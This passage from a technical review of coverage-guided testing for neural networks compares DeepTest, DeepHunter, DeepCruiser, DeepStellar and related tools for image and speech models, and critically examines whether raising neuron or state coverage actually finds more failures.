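These decisions depend on the tester's settings. At t = 0.35, the two seeds would activate A and C, and the rotated picture would add B, so neuron coverage would rise from 2/3 to 3/3. The calculation doesn't use the network's answer, so the network can classify a variant correctly even when that variant raises coverage, and can misclassify one that doesn't.

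### DeepTest's greedy search

DeepTest tests steering networks, but the same search could be used on a classifier. Tian and colleagues tested Chauffeur, Epoch and Rambo, three networks that had done well in a driving competition. They count a neuron as activated when its output, scaled relative to its layer, exceeds 0.2. Each neuron in a convolutional layer applies a filter across the whole picture and produces a grid of outputs, so they average the grid.

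DeepTest argues that neuron coverage is worth using because it is related to what the network does. The rank correlation between coverage and steering angle was 0.78 for Epoch but only about −0.1 for the other two networks. With thousands of pictures, a correlation of −0.1 is statistically significant, but it is too weak to help much in predicting which pictures make the network steer differently.

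They first measured single transformations, applying seven operations at ten settings each to 1,000 road pictures. For Epoch, the median increase in activated neurons ranged from 21% for blur to 398% for shear. For the convolutional part of Chauffeur, rotation had the largest effect at 134%, while zoom added less than 1%. Every operation added less than 0.5% in Chauffeur's recurrent part, which works on features from the previous 100 frames.

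Different operations also activated different neurons. When two operations were applied separately to the same picture, typically only about a third of the neurons that either version activated in Epoch were activated by both. This suggested that combining operations would cover more of the network.

DeepTest uses a greedy search to find useful combinations, accepting only changes that bring an immediate gain. It keeps a stack of pictures, initially the seeds, and applies two randomly chosen operations with random parameters to the top one. If the result raises coverage, DeepTest saves it as a test, puts it on the stack, and adds both operations to a queue. On the next attempt with the same picture, it takes one operation from the queue and pairs it with a random one. After a set number of unsuccessful attempts, it moves on to the picture now on top of the stack.

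The queue stores the kind of operation that worked but not its parameter. Suppose a rotation of 6 degrees and a brightness increase of 30 together activate a new neuron. The next attempt on the original picture will rotate it again, perhaps by 12 degrees, and might add blur.

The algorithm as printed does not check how much a picture has changed in total. Each saved picture goes back on the stack and can receive two more operations, so after three rounds a picture may have gone through six.

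The table gives the share of neurons activated by 100 seeds, by 7,000 variants with one operation each, and by the variants from the guided search. Tian and colleagues measured Rambo's three sub-networks separately.

| Network | Seeds | Single operations | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur (convolutional part) | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, sub-network 1 | 44% | 57% | 64% |
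| Rambo, sub-network 2 | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, sub-network 3 | 97% | 97% | 98% |

Tian and colleagues give the overall improvement over the seeds as around 100%. The average over the five rows is lower, at 75%, because the seeds already covered almost all of the last sub-network.

The guided search reached its coverage totals with 254 pictures for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo, not counting the pictures it tried and rejected. The guided pictures also went through at least two operations each, while the 7,000 went through one. The extra coverage could therefore come from combining operations rather than from the guidance. A comparison with randomly chosen pairs of operations would have distinguished the two explanations.

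### Steering errors and false alarms

DeepTest reports an error when a prediction's squared error is more than λ times the network's usual squared error, so the number of errors it reports depends heavily on λ. For single transformations, Tian and colleagues counted 23,391 errors at λ = 1, 330 at λ = 5, and 3 at λ = 10.

DeepTest's main results use λ = 5, which is lenient. The networks output the steering angle as a fraction of the 25-degree maximum, and Chauffeur's average squared error is 0.06. If that error is on the same scale, DeepTest accepts differences of up to √(5 × 0.06) = 0.55, or nearly 14 degrees. The errors it reports are therefore large departures from the driver's angle, and it does not count many smaller ones.

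For single operations, they counted errors only at settings where the network's average squared error stayed within 0.03 of its error on the original pictures. This filter removes large rotations, which can change the correct angle, but it also removes any setting that causes real failures on most pictures, so the 330 may be an undercount. They could not apply the filter to the guided search, because each of its pictures combines several operations.

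Tian and colleagues then looked through the reported errors for pictures on which the network's output was in fact safe:

| Source of the pictures | Reported errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 330 | 27 (8.2%) |
| Guided search | 820 | 46 (5.6%) |
| Rain effect | 741 | 23 (3.1%) |
| Fog effect | 4,448 | 34 (0.8%) |
| Total | 6,339 | 130 (2.1%) |

The researchers' running text swaps the figures for rain and fog. They made both fixed effects with Adobe Photoshop filters and did not use coverage to choose them. The guided search accounts for only 13% of the errors, while Rambo's errors in fog alone make up 65%.

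The false-alarm rate is low, but the people who built the tool also judged the pictures, and they call the check subjective and approximate. Judging a safe steering angle from one altered picture is also harder than reading a digit, particularly after a rotation or a shear.

### DeepHunter's search loop

DeepHunter works with batches of pictures, because a network can process many pictures at once. Each round has five steps.

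First, DeepHunter chooses a batch B from its pool, favouring those it has used least. If it has already used the batch f(B) times, the selection probability is

$$P(B) = \begin{cases} 1 - f(B)/\gamma & \text{if } f(B) < (1 - p_{min})\,\gamma \\ p_{min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The tester sets γ and the minimum probability $p_{min}$. With γ = 20 and $p_{min}$ = 0.1, a new batch has a probability of 1. The probability falls to 0.5 after ten uses and stays at 0.1 from the eighteenth use onward, so old batches are still selected occasionally.

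DeepHunter then samples pictures from the batch and decides how many variants to make of each. It gives more to pictures with more room for change under its pixel test. Xie and colleagues estimate the room left for a variant s′ with reference image s as

$$\beta \times 255 \times size(s) - \sum |s' - s|$$

where the sum runs over all pixels. For an MNIST digit with β = 0.2, an unaltered seed has 0.2 × 255 × 784 = 39,984 units of room. A variant that is 40 brighter everywhere has used 31,360 of them and has 8,624 left. If DeepHunter shared 100 variants between the two pictures in proportion to their room, the seed would get 82 and the brightened picture 18.

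In the third step, DeepHunter transforms the pictures with random operations and parameters that satisfy the validity rule. In the fourth, it runs the network on the results. When a variant changes the network's answer, DeepHunter records it as a failed test and doesn't transform it further, so every failure is the first in its chain.

In the last step, the variants that passed form a new batch. DeepHunter measures the coverage of the whole batch and adds the batch to the pool if coverage has risen, so one image that raises coverage is enough to keep all the others. To stop tiny differences from counting as progress, DeepHunter divides each neuron's values into equal intervals and ignores an output that falls in an interval already reached.

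### Results on seven networks

Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter in 2018 on three datasets and seven networks: three LeNet models for MNIST, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, and MobileNet and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They ran it for 24 hours on every network with each of six criteria. The searches began with 1,000 correctly classified seeds per network, or 500 for ImageNet.

The coverage figures below are averages over the seven networks, and the last column adds up the distinct error-triggering inputs.

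| Guiding criterion | Coverage of the seeds | Coverage after 24 hours | Error-triggering inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 28.3% | 33.9% | 19,500 |
| k-multisection | 28.8% | 75.8% | 34,600 |
| Boundary | 0.4% | 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Strong activation | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49,400 |
| Top-k | 41.4% | 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Bottom-k | 28.2% | 32.2% | 54,200 |

A larger gain in coverage did not mean that a search found more errors. K-multisection coverage rose by 47 percentage points and bottom-k coverage by only 4, but the search guided by bottom-k coverage found over 50% more errors than the one guided by k-multisection coverage.

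The totals also obscure a difference between small and large networks in which criterion led to more errors. On the three MNIST networks, neuron coverage led to 14,500 errors and k-multisection coverage to 2,400. On the other four, neuron coverage led to 5,000 and k-multisection coverage to 32,200, so a tester could not have used the MNIST results to pick a criterion for ImageNet.

The search guided by neuron coverage found no errors on ResNet-20. After 24 batches, no new variant activated another neuron, so the pool stayed the same and every new variant was one step away from a picture already in it. Xie and colleagues explain that a single step under their conservative limits rarely causes an error. Coverage under the other five criteria kept rising on the same network, so the search could build longer chains of transformations, and it found between 6,100 and 7,900 errors with each criterion.

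If that explanation is right, DeepHunter's single steps must have been much milder than Engstrom and colleagues' random rotations and shifts, which caused many errors on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-20 result also means that a criterion affects the error count partly by determining how much change can accumulate. Longer chains move pictures further from the seed, which makes errors more likely whether or not the newly reached neurons matter.

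Xie and colleagues' tables include no run in which DeepHunter kept variants regardless of coverage, so readers can compare the six criteria with one another but not with random choice. The number of distinct inputs is also a poor guide to the number of distinct weaknesses. The 54,200 inputs found under bottom-k coverage came from at most 6,000 seeds, an average of at least nine per seed, and many probably fail for the same reason.

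The generated pictures were also useful for comparing versions of a network. Xie and colleagues took the ones that the fully trained LeNet-5 classified correctly and tested two earlier snapshots of the same network on them. The snapshots scored 98.3% and 98.9% on the ordinary test set, but 88.4% and 96.9% on pictures generated under boundary coverage. The gap was smaller on pictures generated under neuron coverage, where they scored 95.4% and 97.7%.

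A similar comparison tested quantisation, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The seeds revealed no differences between the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of any network. Depending on the criterion, the generated pictures revealed 23 to 100 differences for LeNet-5 and about 11,800 to 58,700 for ResNet-50.

DeepTest's results are from 2017 and DeepHunter's from 2018, and the networks are small by later standards. The largest, ResNet-50, has 94,059 neurons by the researchers' count, and the smallest has 52.

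### Search strategies since 2018

DeepHunter uses coverage to decide which transformed images to keep, but it picks each operation and parameter at random. Many later tools also use coverage to help choose the transformation. The survey by Guo and colleagues describes several ways of doing this.

Population-based methods improve a group of candidate transformations over many rounds. DeepEvolution (2019) scores a candidate by counting the neurons that the variant activates but its seed doesn't, and the neurons that no earlier input has activated. High-scoring candidates guide the next round. If a rotation of 12 degrees scores well, the search can try similar angles, whereas DeepTest would record only that some rotation had worked. SENSEI (2020) uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters the best candidates. It can score them by coverage or by the network's loss, which measures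 how wrong the network's output is.

DeepSmartFuzzer (2020) uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each node of the tree is a version of the image, and each branch is a change to it. The search picks a promising node, adds possible next changes, and tries where they lead. It then passes the coverage gain back up the tree as a reward. It chooses each change in two stages, first a region of the image and then an operation.

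Tree search can find combinations that a greedy search misses. Suppose darkening the left half of a picture activates nothing new in the network, but darkening and then blurring it does. A greedy search that tries one change at a time discards the darkened picture immediately. A tree search can credit the later gain to the darkening step and return to it. However, it has to run the network on many sequences that activate nothing new.

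Other tools changed the order in which the search uses seeds. DLRegion (2023) starts with images on which the network has low confidence, because a small change to them is more likely to change the network's prediction. CriticalFuzz (2024) weighs a seed's potential to raise coverage against how often the search has already used it. TensorFuzz (2019) changed the rule for keeping a variant. It keeps a variant if the distance between its neuron outputs and those of the nearest input already kept exceeds a threshold.

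Gradient methods aim at a chosen neuron instead of trying transformations to see what they activate. They go back to DeepXplore, in which Pei and colleagues pick an inactive neuron n and change the picture x to increase

$$\sum_{i \ne j} F_i(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here $F_i(x)[c]$ is the probability that network i gives to the original class c, and $f_n(x)$ is the neuron's output. The first two terms push network j's prediction away from those of the other networks, and the third pushes the neuron's output toward its threshold. A larger $\lambda_2$ gives coverage more weight relative to disagreement between the networks. ADAPT (2020) refines the choice of neurons using 29 features, such as whether a neuron has ever been active and how large its weights are.

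Some recent tools replace fixed operations such as rotation and blur with generative models, which create new images. CAGFuzz (2022) and GENFUZZER (2023) use these models to produce variants of a seed image, and keep those that raise coverage and remain similar enough to the seed. DeepWalk (2024) uses a generative model to represent an image as a list of numbers, then changes the list in small steps. It adjusts the direction and size of each step according to which earlier steps raised coverage. These methods can make changes that no combination of eight fixed operations would produce, such as a different background. But the tester can no longer limit the change by setting a maximum angle or brightness, so label preservation depends on the generative model and on an automatic measure of similarity.

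It is hard to tell which of these strategies works best. Guo and colleagues surveyed 89 papers, found that researchers evaluate the strategies in many different ways, and called for standard benchmarks. Of those papers, 64 used MNIST and 48 used CIFAR-10, while only 25 used ImageNet, so most of the evidence comes from images 28 or 32 pixels wide.

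## Coverage-guided choice of transformations for speech recognisers

DeepHunter's coverage criteria suit networks that process a whole picture in one pass. DeepCruiser tests DeepSpeech, a recurrent speech-recognition network, and so needs a different way to decide which variants exercise something new.

### Why recurrent networks needed other criteria

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates it after every slice of sound. From the current state $s_i$ and the next slice $x_i$, it computes a new state and an output:

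$$(s_{i+1},\, y_i) = f(s_i,\, x_i), \qquad s_0 = 0$$

Each recording produces a sequence of states, which Du and colleagues call a trace. In DeepSpeech 0.3.0, each state has 2,048 numbers, so the trace of a three-second recording cut into 300 slices has 614,400 numbers.

To apply neuron coverage to such a network, a tester can "unroll" it, treating every step as a separate layer. But the number of neurons then depends on the length of the recording. Speeding up the three-second recording by a factor of 1.1 removes about 27 of the 300 layers, so the coverage figure changes even if the remaining neurons behave as before. *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up to DeepCruiser, adds that an unrolled layer has no fixed role, since the fiftieth layer may process a vowel in one recording and a silence in another.

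Counting each of the 2,048 units only once per recording would keep the total constant. But it would also ignore the order of events, and each unit would have 300 chances to exceed the threshold, so coverage might have little room to rise. Tian and colleagues' transformations hardly raised neuron coverage in the recurrent part of Chauffeur.

### From hidden states to a grid

DeepCruiser first records which states the network passes through on its training data. Du and colleagues used a random 20% of the data, which still gave them roughly 44 million states, or about 90 billion numbers in total.

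Very few of these states are exactly alike, so DeepCruiser groups them. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the states vary most, and keeps only the first k. Each state then has k coordinates instead of 2,048. DeepCruiser divides each of these k axes into m equal intervals between the lowest value, $lb$, and the highest, $ub$. A coordinate z falls in interval number

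$$j = \left\lfloor m\,\frac{z - lb}{ub - lb} \right\rfloor$$

counting from 0. The intervals form a grid of $m^k$ cells, and DeepCruiser treats all states in one cell as the same. It records the cells that the training data visited and the transitions between them, including steps that stay in the same cell.

Du and colleagues used k = 3 throughout, so they discarded 2,045 of the 2,048 directions. They do not report how much of the variation the remaining three capture. Two states that differ only in the discarded directions are assigned to the same cell, even if the difference changes the transcript.

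### The criteria on a small grid

Let $\hat{S}_M$ be the cells that the training data visited and $\hat{S}_T$ the cells that the tests visit. Basic state coverage is the share of the training cells that the tests reach:

$$BSCov = \frac{|\hat{S}_T \cap \hat{S}_M|}{|\hat{S}_M|}$$

Basic transition coverage applies the same calculation to transitions, with $\hat{\delta}_M$ for those seen in training and $\hat{\delta}_T$ for those seen in the tests:

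$$BTCov = \frac{|\hat{\delta}_T \cap \hat{\delta}_M|}{|\hat{\delta}_M|}$$

The k-step boundary coverage is measured on cells that lie outside the training cells but within k steps of them. It is the share of these cells that the tests reach. Here k is a chosen number of steps, unrelated to the number of dimensions. The number of steps between two cells is the sum of the differences between their interval numbers, so cells (0, 0) and (1, 2) are three steps apart.

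Suppose a grid has two dimensions with three intervals each, which makes nine cells, including A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0), C at (1, 1) and D at (2, 1). Training consisted of two recordings, one passing through A, A, B, C and the other through A, B, B, D. It visited four cells and produced five distinct transitions: A→A, A→B, B→C, B→B and B→D. Four of the five unvisited cells are one step from a visited cell, including E at (2, 2).

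Each row below shows the combined coverage of its own recording and all those above it.

| Recording | Cells visited | State | Transition | One-step boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | A, A, B, C | 3/4 | 3/5 | 0/4 |
| Seed, speeded up | A, B, C | 3/4 | 3/5 | 0/4 |
| Seed with noise | A, B, B, C | 3/4 | 4/5 | 0/4 |
| Seed, filtered | A, B, D, E | 4/4 | 5/5 | 1/4 |

The noisy recording stays in B for an extra step, so a search guided by transition coverage would keep it, while one guided by state coverage would discard it. The filtered recording reaches D for the first time and then moves to E, which is outside the training cells.

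None of the three criteria counts a new transition between two familiar cells. If a variant made the network jump from C back to A, which never happened in training, coverage would not rise, even though the jump might well indicate a problem.

DeepCruiser also groups sounds into cells, and two further criteria take account of the sounds the network receives in each state cell. Input space coverage compares the kinds of sound the network receives in each state cell from the tests with those it receives there from the training data. Weighted input coverage also uses the probability of each transition after a given kind of sound, so common transitions count more than rare ones.

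### The search loop

DeepCruiser starts with a queue of seed recordings. It takes one, randomly picks an operation that its one-per-group rule still allows, applies it with a random parameter, and runs the recogniser on the resulting variant. If the transcript has too many errors, DeepCruiser stores the variant as a failed test and does not transform it again. If the variant passes, DeepCruiser adds it to the queue if it raises coverage and discards it otherwise.

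DeepCruiser therefore uses coverage to choose which variants to transform further, but not which transformation to try next. It keeps or discards each recording individually, whereas DeepHunter keeps or discards whole batches.

### How the error limit affects the verdict

A variant fails when its word error rate (WER) or character error rate exceeds a limit. The character error rate uses the same formula as WER but counts characters instead of words. The faulty transcript of "turn off the light in the kitchen" in the earlier example had a WER of 43%, but it has eight errors in 33 characters, a character error rate of 24%. With a limit of 30%, it would fail on WER but pass on character error rate. Du and colleagues do not state the limit they used.

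The same limit is also stricter for short sentences. At 20%, a four-word command fails with one wrong word, while a twenty-word sentence can have four and still pass.

The recogniser's errors on the seed count towards the variant's WER limit. If the recogniser already gets three words wrong in a twenty-word seed, two more errors bring the variant to 25% and it fails, whereas a variant of a perfectly transcribed seed of the same length would need five errors to fail. If the seed's WER is already above the limit, even a variant with an inaudible change is counted as a failure.

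A tester can avoid this by setting the limit on the rise in WER from seed to variant, or by using only seeds with a WER of zero. Perfect seeds are easier to interpret, but they are probably clearer than average, so the results may not apply to the accented or noisy speech that recognisers find hardest. A perfect transcript can also only get worse, so some of the errors may reflect general instability, like the shifts in Wani and colleagues' image tests that corrected almost as many answers as they spoiled.

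Differences in spelling can inflate the error count too. Lau, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?*, convert both texts to lower case, remove punctuation except apostrophes, expand abbreviations such as "Mr", and write numerals as words before comparing them. Without these steps, a recogniser that writes "1" for "one" would appear to have made a mistake.

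### Twelve hours on DeepSpeech

Du and colleagues ran DeepCruiser for 12 hours from 100 seeds, guided by basic state coverage, and reported results for four grids.

| Intervals per axis | Cells in the grid | Cells visited in training | Coverage of the seeds | Coverage after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 553 | 26.1% | 43.2% |
| 20 | 8,000 | 3,291 | 20.1% | 40.5% |
| 50 | 125,000 | 40,589 | 12.3% | 36.2% |
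| 100 | 1,000,000 | 263,106 | 5.5% | 28.4% |

They conclude that DeepCruiser is more effective with finer grids, because coverage rose by 66% of its starting value on the coarsest grid and by 416% on the finest. Most of that difference arises because coverage started much lower on the finest grid. The gains range only from 17 to 24 percentage points.

The search reached new cells, but the experiment had no unguided run for comparison. Random transformations of the same 100 seeds would also have reached new cells in 12 hours, though it is not known how many. Du and colleagues left the other four criteria to future work.

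They also found that the generated recordings had a higher average WER when the search used a finer grid. They attribute this to the larger number of states covered, but longer chains of transformations could also explain it. On a fine grid, almost any change reaches a new cell, so the search keeps more variants and transforms them again. DeepHunter's results on ResNet-20 suggested the same effect for images.

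Du and colleagues checked by hand that the 100 seeds were clear, but report no listening test on the variants. They acknowledge that some failures may be false positives, so the average WER may include errors on speech that people could not understand either.

### State changes and transcription errors

The argument for guiding the search by state coverage rests on a link between changes in the network's states and errors in its transcripts. To measure it, Du and colleagues made 10,000 variants of 100 perfectly transcribed seeds. They compared the cells that each variant x and its seed y visited, using the Jaccard index:

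$$J(x,y) = \frac{|\hat{S}_x \cap \hat{S}_y|}{|\hat{S}_x \cup \hat{S}_y|}$$

A value of 1 means that the two recordings visited the same cells, and 0 means that they shared none. Variants with more errors tended to have lower values. Du and colleagues call the correlation strong but show it only as a scatter plot. *DeepStellar*, also by Du and colleagues, gives figures for the same recogniser. The rank correlation between state similarity and the number of changed words ranged from −0.36 to −0.62, depending on the grid.

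Stronger distortion could produce such a correlation by itself. Suppose light noise gives a similarity of 0.8 and a WER of 5%, while heavy noise gives 0.3 and 40%. Pooling the two sets produces a clear correlation even if similarity is unrelated to errors among recordings with equal noise. A tester could then find just as many errors by adding more noise, without looking inside the network. Comparing variants made with the same operation at the same strength would show whether similarity predicts errors independently of distortion strength, but neither paper does this.

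Some correlation is also unavoidable, because the network computes its transcript from its states, so the transcript cannot change unless the states do.

This experiment compared each variant with its own seed, but the search keeps a variant only if it reaches a cell that no recording in the queue has visited. A variant can differ greatly from its seed and still visit only cells that other seeds have covered.

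A finer grid doesn't necessarily give a better measure. On the finest of DeepCruiser's grids, more than 85% of the variants had a Jaccard index of 0.1 or less, although Du and colleagues had made only very small changes. They take this as evidence that the grid distinguishes recordings well. But a criterion that counts nearly every variant as new is a poor filter, which is also why DeepHunter does not use top-k patterns. In *DeepStellar*, the correlation with changed words weakened from −0.52 to −0.41 when the number of intervals on three axes rose from 10 to 80.

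### DeepStellar

*DeepStellar* keeps the grid but replaces the two input-based criteria with weighted versions of state and transition coverage. It also tests how different kinds of altered speech affect coverage. For DeepSpeech 0.1.1, an older version, Du and colleagues started with 100 clean recordings and added either 1,100 mildly altered ones or 1,100 adversarial ones, which an attacker's algorithm had tuned to produce a chosen command.

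| Recordings | State coverage, k = 3 | Transition coverage, k = 3 | State coverage, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 67.9% | 23.5% | 13.7% |
| Clean and mildly altered | 74.5% | 37.9% | 26.0% |
| Clean and adversarial | 74.1% | 44.0% | 35.4% |

Both grids have ten intervals per axis. On the three-dimensional grid, the attacks raised state coverage no more than the mild changes did, although the attacks caused larger errors. Transition coverage and the six-dimensional grid better distinguished the attacks from the mild changes. Boundary coverage stayed at 0.2% or below on every grid reported for this recogniser, even with the attacks, so it would give a search little guidance.

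*DeepStellar* also includes the comparison with random testing that DeepCruiser lacks, but only on small recurrent networks that classify MNIST digits. The table shows the number of distinct failures after six hours, averaged over five runs.

| Search | First network (LSTM) | Second network (GRU) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by state coverage | 87,596 | 69,777 |
| Guided by transition coverage | 41,614 | 35,228 |
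| Random | 2,219 | 19,738 |
| DeepTest, guided by neuron coverage | 300 | 244 |

State coverage found 3.5 times as many failures as random testing on the GRU network and 39 times as many on the LSTM network. The two networks are almost equally accurate, and the paper's abstract claims only "three times more" failures, so the figure of 2,219 may be a misprint. The paper does not say whether the random search transformed its own variants again. If it did not, the guided searches had the advantage of applying longer chains of transformations.

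Higher coverage did not mean more failures here either. On the LSTM network, the state-guided search covered only 53% of the transitions, compared with 74% for random testing, but found far more failures. This result is better evidence against neuron coverage for recurrent networks. *RNN-Test*, which presents another tool from 2019, also reports that guidance by the tool's own state coverage outperformed guidance by neuron coverage.

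### Comparing several recognisers

DeepCruiser needs access to the network's hidden states, which commercial online speech recognisers do not normally provide. It also works only on recurrent networks and needs recordings with correct transcripts. *CrossASR* (Asyrofi, Thung and colleagues, 2020) avoids all three requirements. It converts written sentences to audio with a text-to-speech program and gives the audio to several recognisers, using each written sentence as the correct transcript.

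Suppose the sentence is "turn off the light". If three recognisers transcribe it correctly and a fourth writes "turn of the light", CrossASR records a failed test for the fourth. If all four get it wrong, the test is inconclusive, because the synthetic voice may have been unclear. A transcript must match the sentence exactly after spelling is normalised, which amounts to a WER limit of zero. CrossASR uses the other recognisers to help check that the audio is intelligible, whereas DeepCruiser relies on its limits on transformations.

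Asyrofi and colleagues tested four recognisers on 20,000 sentences from the European Parliament. Google's synthetic voice led to 13,572 failed tests and Espeak's to 1,064. A follow-up paper, *CrossASR++* (Asyrofi, Yang and Lo, 2021), explains that less advanced voices produce more invalid audio, which tends to leave sentences without a verdict. Espeak's lower number therefore doesn't mean that recognisers handle its voice better.

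The number of failures also depends on which recognisers are included. When Asyrofi and colleagues added a fifth, the number of failed tests for the four original, unchanged recognisers rose by between 8% and 40%, because the new one correctly transcribed some sentences that all the others got wrong. An error that every recogniser makes goes undetected, as in DeepXplore.

CrossASR uses a text classifier instead of coverage to learn from earlier results which sentences are likely to cause failures. CrossASR++ found 1,574 failed tests without a classifier and 2,577 with the best one in the same time. A similar comparison with and without guidance would have shown whether DeepCruiser's guidance was useful. *ASDF* (2023) lists two weaknesses of CrossASR++: it needs a large collection of sentences to find enough failures, and it reports only how many it found, which gives developers little help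 in fixing them. The paper's tool addresses the first weakness by building new test sentences around known errors.

Human checkers confirmed 97% of a sample of CrossASR's failures, meaning that a person could understand the audio but the recogniser transcribed it wrongly. But a recogniser may fail on a synthetic voice and still transcribe a human voice correctly. Lau and colleagues tested five recognisers on human recordings of the same sentences. They counted a failure as a false alarm if the recogniser transcribed the human version correctly and at least one other recogniser also failed on the synthetic version. Between 13% and 34% of the failures were false alarms, depending on the recogniser. DeepCruiser avoids this problem by starting from human speech.

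### Comparing groups of speakers

AequeVox, a tool by Rajan and colleagues, tests speech recognisers for unequal treatment of speakers. According to the survey *Fairness Testing* (2022), it applies eight kinds of change, such as noise, dropped audio and filters, to recordings from different demographic groups. It then compares how much the error rate rises in each group and reports a fairness bug if the difference exceeds a limit.

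For example, noise might raise the WER from 8% to 14% for one group and from 12% to 27% for another. The rises are 6 and 15 points, a difference of 9, which AequeVox would report if the limit were 5 points. Because AequeVox compares the rises, it does not count errors that the recogniser already made on the unaltered recordings.

The comparison is also still valid if the change makes speech somewhat less intelligible, provided that people find both groups equally hard to understand. Adding noise at a fixed level breaks this condition if one group's recordings are quieter, and the tool may then report a microphone problem as unfairness by the recogniser. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) includes a similar test in its formal definitions of fairness. It requires the gap between groups to stay within a bound when every group's recordings undergo the same realistic changes.

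### Recognisers built on transformers

Newer recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper are transformers. Whisper's encoder uses self-attention to relate distant parts of a recording directly instead of passing one state from slice to slice, so it has no direct counterpart to DeepCruiser's trace. But Whisper's decoder produces the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a tester could build a grid from its internal values at each step, much as researchers have adapted coverage criteria to language models. Results from DeepSpeech would not show whether such a grid helps to find errors.

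DeepCruiser's audio operations, its limits on combining them, and the WER check need only a recording and a transcript, so they work on Whisper unchanged. The same is true of CrossASR and AequeVox. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) also treats Whisper as a black box, but guides its search by the overlap in content words instead of WER.

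Testers can also prioritise test cases without looking inside the model. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritizing Speech Test Cases*, describe a company that wants to extend its recogniser to a new accent and has plenty of text but no recordings. The company cannot measure coverage, because that requires running audio through the model. Their tool, PROPHET, predicts from the text alone which words the recogniser will get wrong and ranks sentences by the expected number of errors.

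Yang and colleagues tested PROPHET on three recognisers, two of them transformers, with 12 datasets each. For the same amount of audio, the recordings PROPHET chose exposed about 13% more word errors on average than those chosen by the next-best method, and PROPHET came first in 35 of the 36 cases. Yang and colleagues did not transform the recordings, but a tester could use the same ranking to choose seeds for DeepCruiser's operations.

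## Whether coverage guidance finds better tests

Coverage guidance rests on the testable claim that keeping variants that raise coverage leads to more failures, or more useful ones, than applying the same transformations at random. The results for DeepTest, DeepHunter and DeepCruiser can't show whether this is true because they include no unguided run for comparison. DeepStellar outperformed random testing, but perhaps only because it used longer chains of transformations.

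### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of coverage-guided and unguided search needs to give both the same budget, preferably the same amount of time. If measuring coverage triples the time spent on each variant, the unguided search can try three variants for every one the guided search tries. Comparing them on equal numbers of variants ignores this difference in speed.

The unguided search also has to transform its own variants again, or the guided search may do better only because its chains of transformations are longer. A tester can have both searches keep variants at the same rate. If the guided search keeps 12% of the variants that pass, the unguided search keeps a random 12%. Chains then grow at a similar rate, and the main remaining difference is whether variants are selected by coverage or at random.

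People should check a sample of failures from both searches, because a search that moves inputs further from their seeds also invalidates more labels. The comparison should also count distinct faults. If a guided search finds 900 failures from 30 seeds and an unguided one finds 400 from 120 seeds, the guided search has the higher raw count, but the unguided one has probably found more different weaknesses. Counting the seeds with at least one failure is a crude but easy correction.

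None of the studies below meets all of these conditions, but several test part of the claim.

### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, built test sets with different levels of neuron coverage and checked whether those with more coverage were better. They used two adversarial attacks, Carlini-Wagner and projected gradient descent (PGD), and added a term to each that rewards coverage. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the search looks for the change δ to a picture x that minimises

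$$a \cdot L(h(x+\delta), y) + \lVert\delta\rVert + \lambda \sum_{l} div(out_l(x+\delta),\, U)$$

The first term falls as the output of the network h moves away from the correct label y, and the second keeps the change small. The third measures how far the outputs in each layer l are from U, a pattern in which all neurons are equally active. A larger λ therefore puts more weight on activating the less active neurons and relatively less on the other two aims.

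They applied this to eight networks: four that classify MNIST digits, two that classify CIFAR-10 photographs and two that steer a car. They made 2,095 test sets of 100 pictures each, varying λ, the targeted layer and the strength of the attack. For each network, attack and activation threshold, they then calculated the correlation between coverage and three properties of the test sets.

The study measured defects found by the share of pictures on which the attack succeeded, and naturalness by two existing scores for judging generated images. The third property was how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes, because a test set that always produces the same wrong answer tests little of the network's behaviour. The study measured this with Pielou's evenness, which is 1 when all classes come up equally often and 0 when only one does. If a digit network answered 3 for half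 the pictures and 8 for the rest, the evenness would be ln 2 / ln 10, or 0.30.

| Property | Improved strongly as coverage rose | Worsened as coverage rose |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenness of predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

A plausible explanation for the evenness result is that pictures of some classes activate more neurons than others even before the search, so searching for coverage pushes every picture towards those classes.

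The result for defects is weaker than the abstract's claim that higher coverage is linked to fewer defects. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a correlation as strong only if it was at least 0.7. For ResNet-56, five of the eight correlations were between 0.52 and 0.59, which would be of some use to a tester. At the three higher activation thresholds, the correlations averaged between −0.08 and 0.09 over the networks, so coverage generally had almost no relationship with defects. The experiment also tested a limited range of coverage. At a threshold of 0.2, the extra term raised ResNet-56's coverage by an average of only 4% of its starting value.

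Comparing the same attacks with and without the extra term is more direct. Without it (λ = 0), the attacks succeeded on 65% of pictures. The success rate fell to 53% at λ = 1 and 35% at λ = 100,000, but this may be only because the extra term gave the attack a second goal that competed with the first. A transformation-based search does not face this trade-off in the same way, because it uses coverage only to decide which variants to keep. Harel-Canada and colleagues used no rotations, zooms or blurs, so their results are evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal, but do not show whether it helps in choosing which variants to keep.

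### DeepHunter with half its operations

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) tested a transformation-based search in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They repeated a 2020 study that had found DeepHunter less effective than PGD, and extended it with a larger network, satellite photographs and a simpler gradient attack.

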